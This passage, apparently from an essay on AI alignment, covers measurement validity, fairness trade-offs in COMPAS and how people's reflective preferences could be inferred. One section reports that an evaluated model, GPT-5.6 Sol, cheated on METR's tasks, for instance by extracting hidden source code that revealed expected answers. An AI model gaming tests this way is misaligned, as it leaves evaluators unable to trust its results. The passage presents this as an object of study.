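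Learning what people want is harder when the AI system itself influences them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they really like the product. People might have bought it because the adverts informed them or because the adverts overrode what they wanted, and more purchase data won't show which explanation is right.

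This premise is easy to overstate, because many judgements are stable. Customers would probably dislike losing their refunds whatever order the questions came in. The argument requires only that some judgements are unstable, though a developer can reasonably care more about the stable ones. The order effect also doesn't prove that people have no underlying preference, since measuring something can change it. A cold thermometer cools a cup of tea, and we can correct for that because we know how heat moves, but we have no comparable theory of what a person would have thought if nobody had asked.

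### Testing a measurement without knowing the truth

Social scientists have long measured constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result, and valid if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains validity as the degree to which differences in scores correspond to differences in the construct. By that standard, the judge in the rubric experiments had a validity problem when an answer could gain points by mentioning an item without discussing it.

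Jacobs and Wallach propose applying these tests to AI systems. In one of their cases, a statistical model of teachers' effectiveness scored an experienced New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability doesn't usually change that fast, so we can doubt the measurement without knowing how good the teacher was.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a model that selected patients for extra care. It was meant to find those with the greatest needs but predicted who would cost the most. Patients with poor access to care cost less even when they are just as ill. Only 18 per cent of the patients the model selected were Black, which was surprisingly low given the worse average health of Black Americans. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs also differed on measures of health that the model hadn't used. These two results showed that cost was a poor proxy for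 need, even without a perfect measure of need.

Measurements can agree without being valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two scores for the risk of reoffending may agree because both count arrests, which include false arrests and miss crimes that don't lead to an arrest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the social scientists' framework to language models used as judges, and associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity.

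Validation stalls when people disagree about what the construct is. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in the US justice system by their risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend.

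A calculation shows why both could be right. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2 will reoffend. In each group, a program flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, equal error rates | Group 2, equal meaning of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 50% | 80% |
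| Share of the others who get flagged | 20% | 20% | 5% |

If the program makes errors at the same rate in both groups, flagged people have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending in one group and a 50 per cent chance in the other. If flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, people in group 1 who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group 2. When the groups' rates of reoffending differ, a program that flags anyone wrongly can't satisfy both definitions. Anybody with the records can check every number in the table, but more records won't settle which row should be equal. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate this openly as a question of values instead of leaving it implicit in the mathematics.

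Measurements of an AI system's abilities can run into the same difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time people need for it, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

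| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Part of the problem was a lack of data. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. More long tasks would narrow the intervals, and clearer instructions might reduce the cheating. But all three estimates come from the same runs, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest.

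The best rule depends on what someone wants to know. A company that plans to hand work to the model cares how often it finishes a task within the rules, so the company should count cheating as failure. This could understate the model's capability, since a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to do it honestly. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art.

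### What people would want on reflection

If people's present judgements are unreliable, perhaps the target is what they would judge with more information and more time to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think resource rationality has the advantage of connecting preferences with how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". Some philosophers go further and hold that facts about value exist regardless of what anyone thinks. Boge quotes Iason Gabriel's definition of values as "natural or non-natural facts about what is good or bad".

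Either view can explain how people can be wrong about what is good for them, which their present judgements can't. The smoker may say he is happy as he is, then change his mind when he learns the state of his lungs. If there is a fact about what he would want on reflection, it exists before anyone asks him. The three premises would then show only that this fact is hard to find.

Reflection is hard to define. Somebody has to choose which information people get, in what order and for how long. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky, who asked people about a well-known puzzle in decision theory and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds and contradicted what they had previously called rational. The arguments may have helped them see the truth, or arguments for the other answer might have been just as persuasive.

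Developers can partly test this by having several groups reflect in different ways and seeing whether they reach the same view. If they do, the details of the procedure matter less and it is more plausible that there is a fact behind the judgements, although a shared upbringing or a shared mistake could also produce agreement. If the groups reach very different views, developers have to choose among the ways of reflecting, and the people who reflected can't settle that choice for them.

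### Choosing an objective instead of inferring it

A developer can also ask people to agree on a standard instead of searching for a hidden set of values. Rodemann and colleagues distinguish empirical alignment, which takes its target from observed human behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which takes it from principles that people state in advance. They oppose using empirical alignment before a system is deployed, mainly because the data can be biased. The people who take part may differ from those who don't, some participants tend to agree with whatever they read, and others favour the first or last option on a list. A larger sample reduces random error but not these biases.

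They also think that people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. The smoker's statement that his health comes first may be a better guide to what he wants than a record of his smoking after meals. But Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about a principle of rational choice, and some changed their view after hearing an argument, so the principles people state can also depend on how they are asked. Still, anyone can read a written principle and object to it, which is much harder with a preference encoded in a reward model's weights.

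Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the standard to fit the system's role. A support assistant should meet the standards of a good support assistant, such as not promising refunds the company can't pay, and it can do so without a complete theory of what its customers value. They propose that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards, and that different systems should follow different ones. People may be able to agree on standards for a particular role, such as a rule about refunds, even if they disagree about what makes a life go well.

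Treating the standard as a choice avoids part of the argument against using data to finish setting it, because no fact about people's hidden values is needed to make a choice correct. The developer can also show who took part and what they agreed. But people can follow a procedure perfectly and still reach a bad agreement. Customers who never heard about the negotiation may have different interests from those who attended, and those who attended may have had little power. Someone who believes in facts about value would add that everybody involved could be wrong.

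Someone must also turn the agreed standard, such as "be honest with customers", into a signal made up of rules, labels or criteria, and the rubric experiments showed how much can go wrong at that stage. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture the intention. Even a perfect list of requirements doesn't determine how the trained system behaves, because two assistants that pass every test can still behave differently in a conversation unlike any the company tested.
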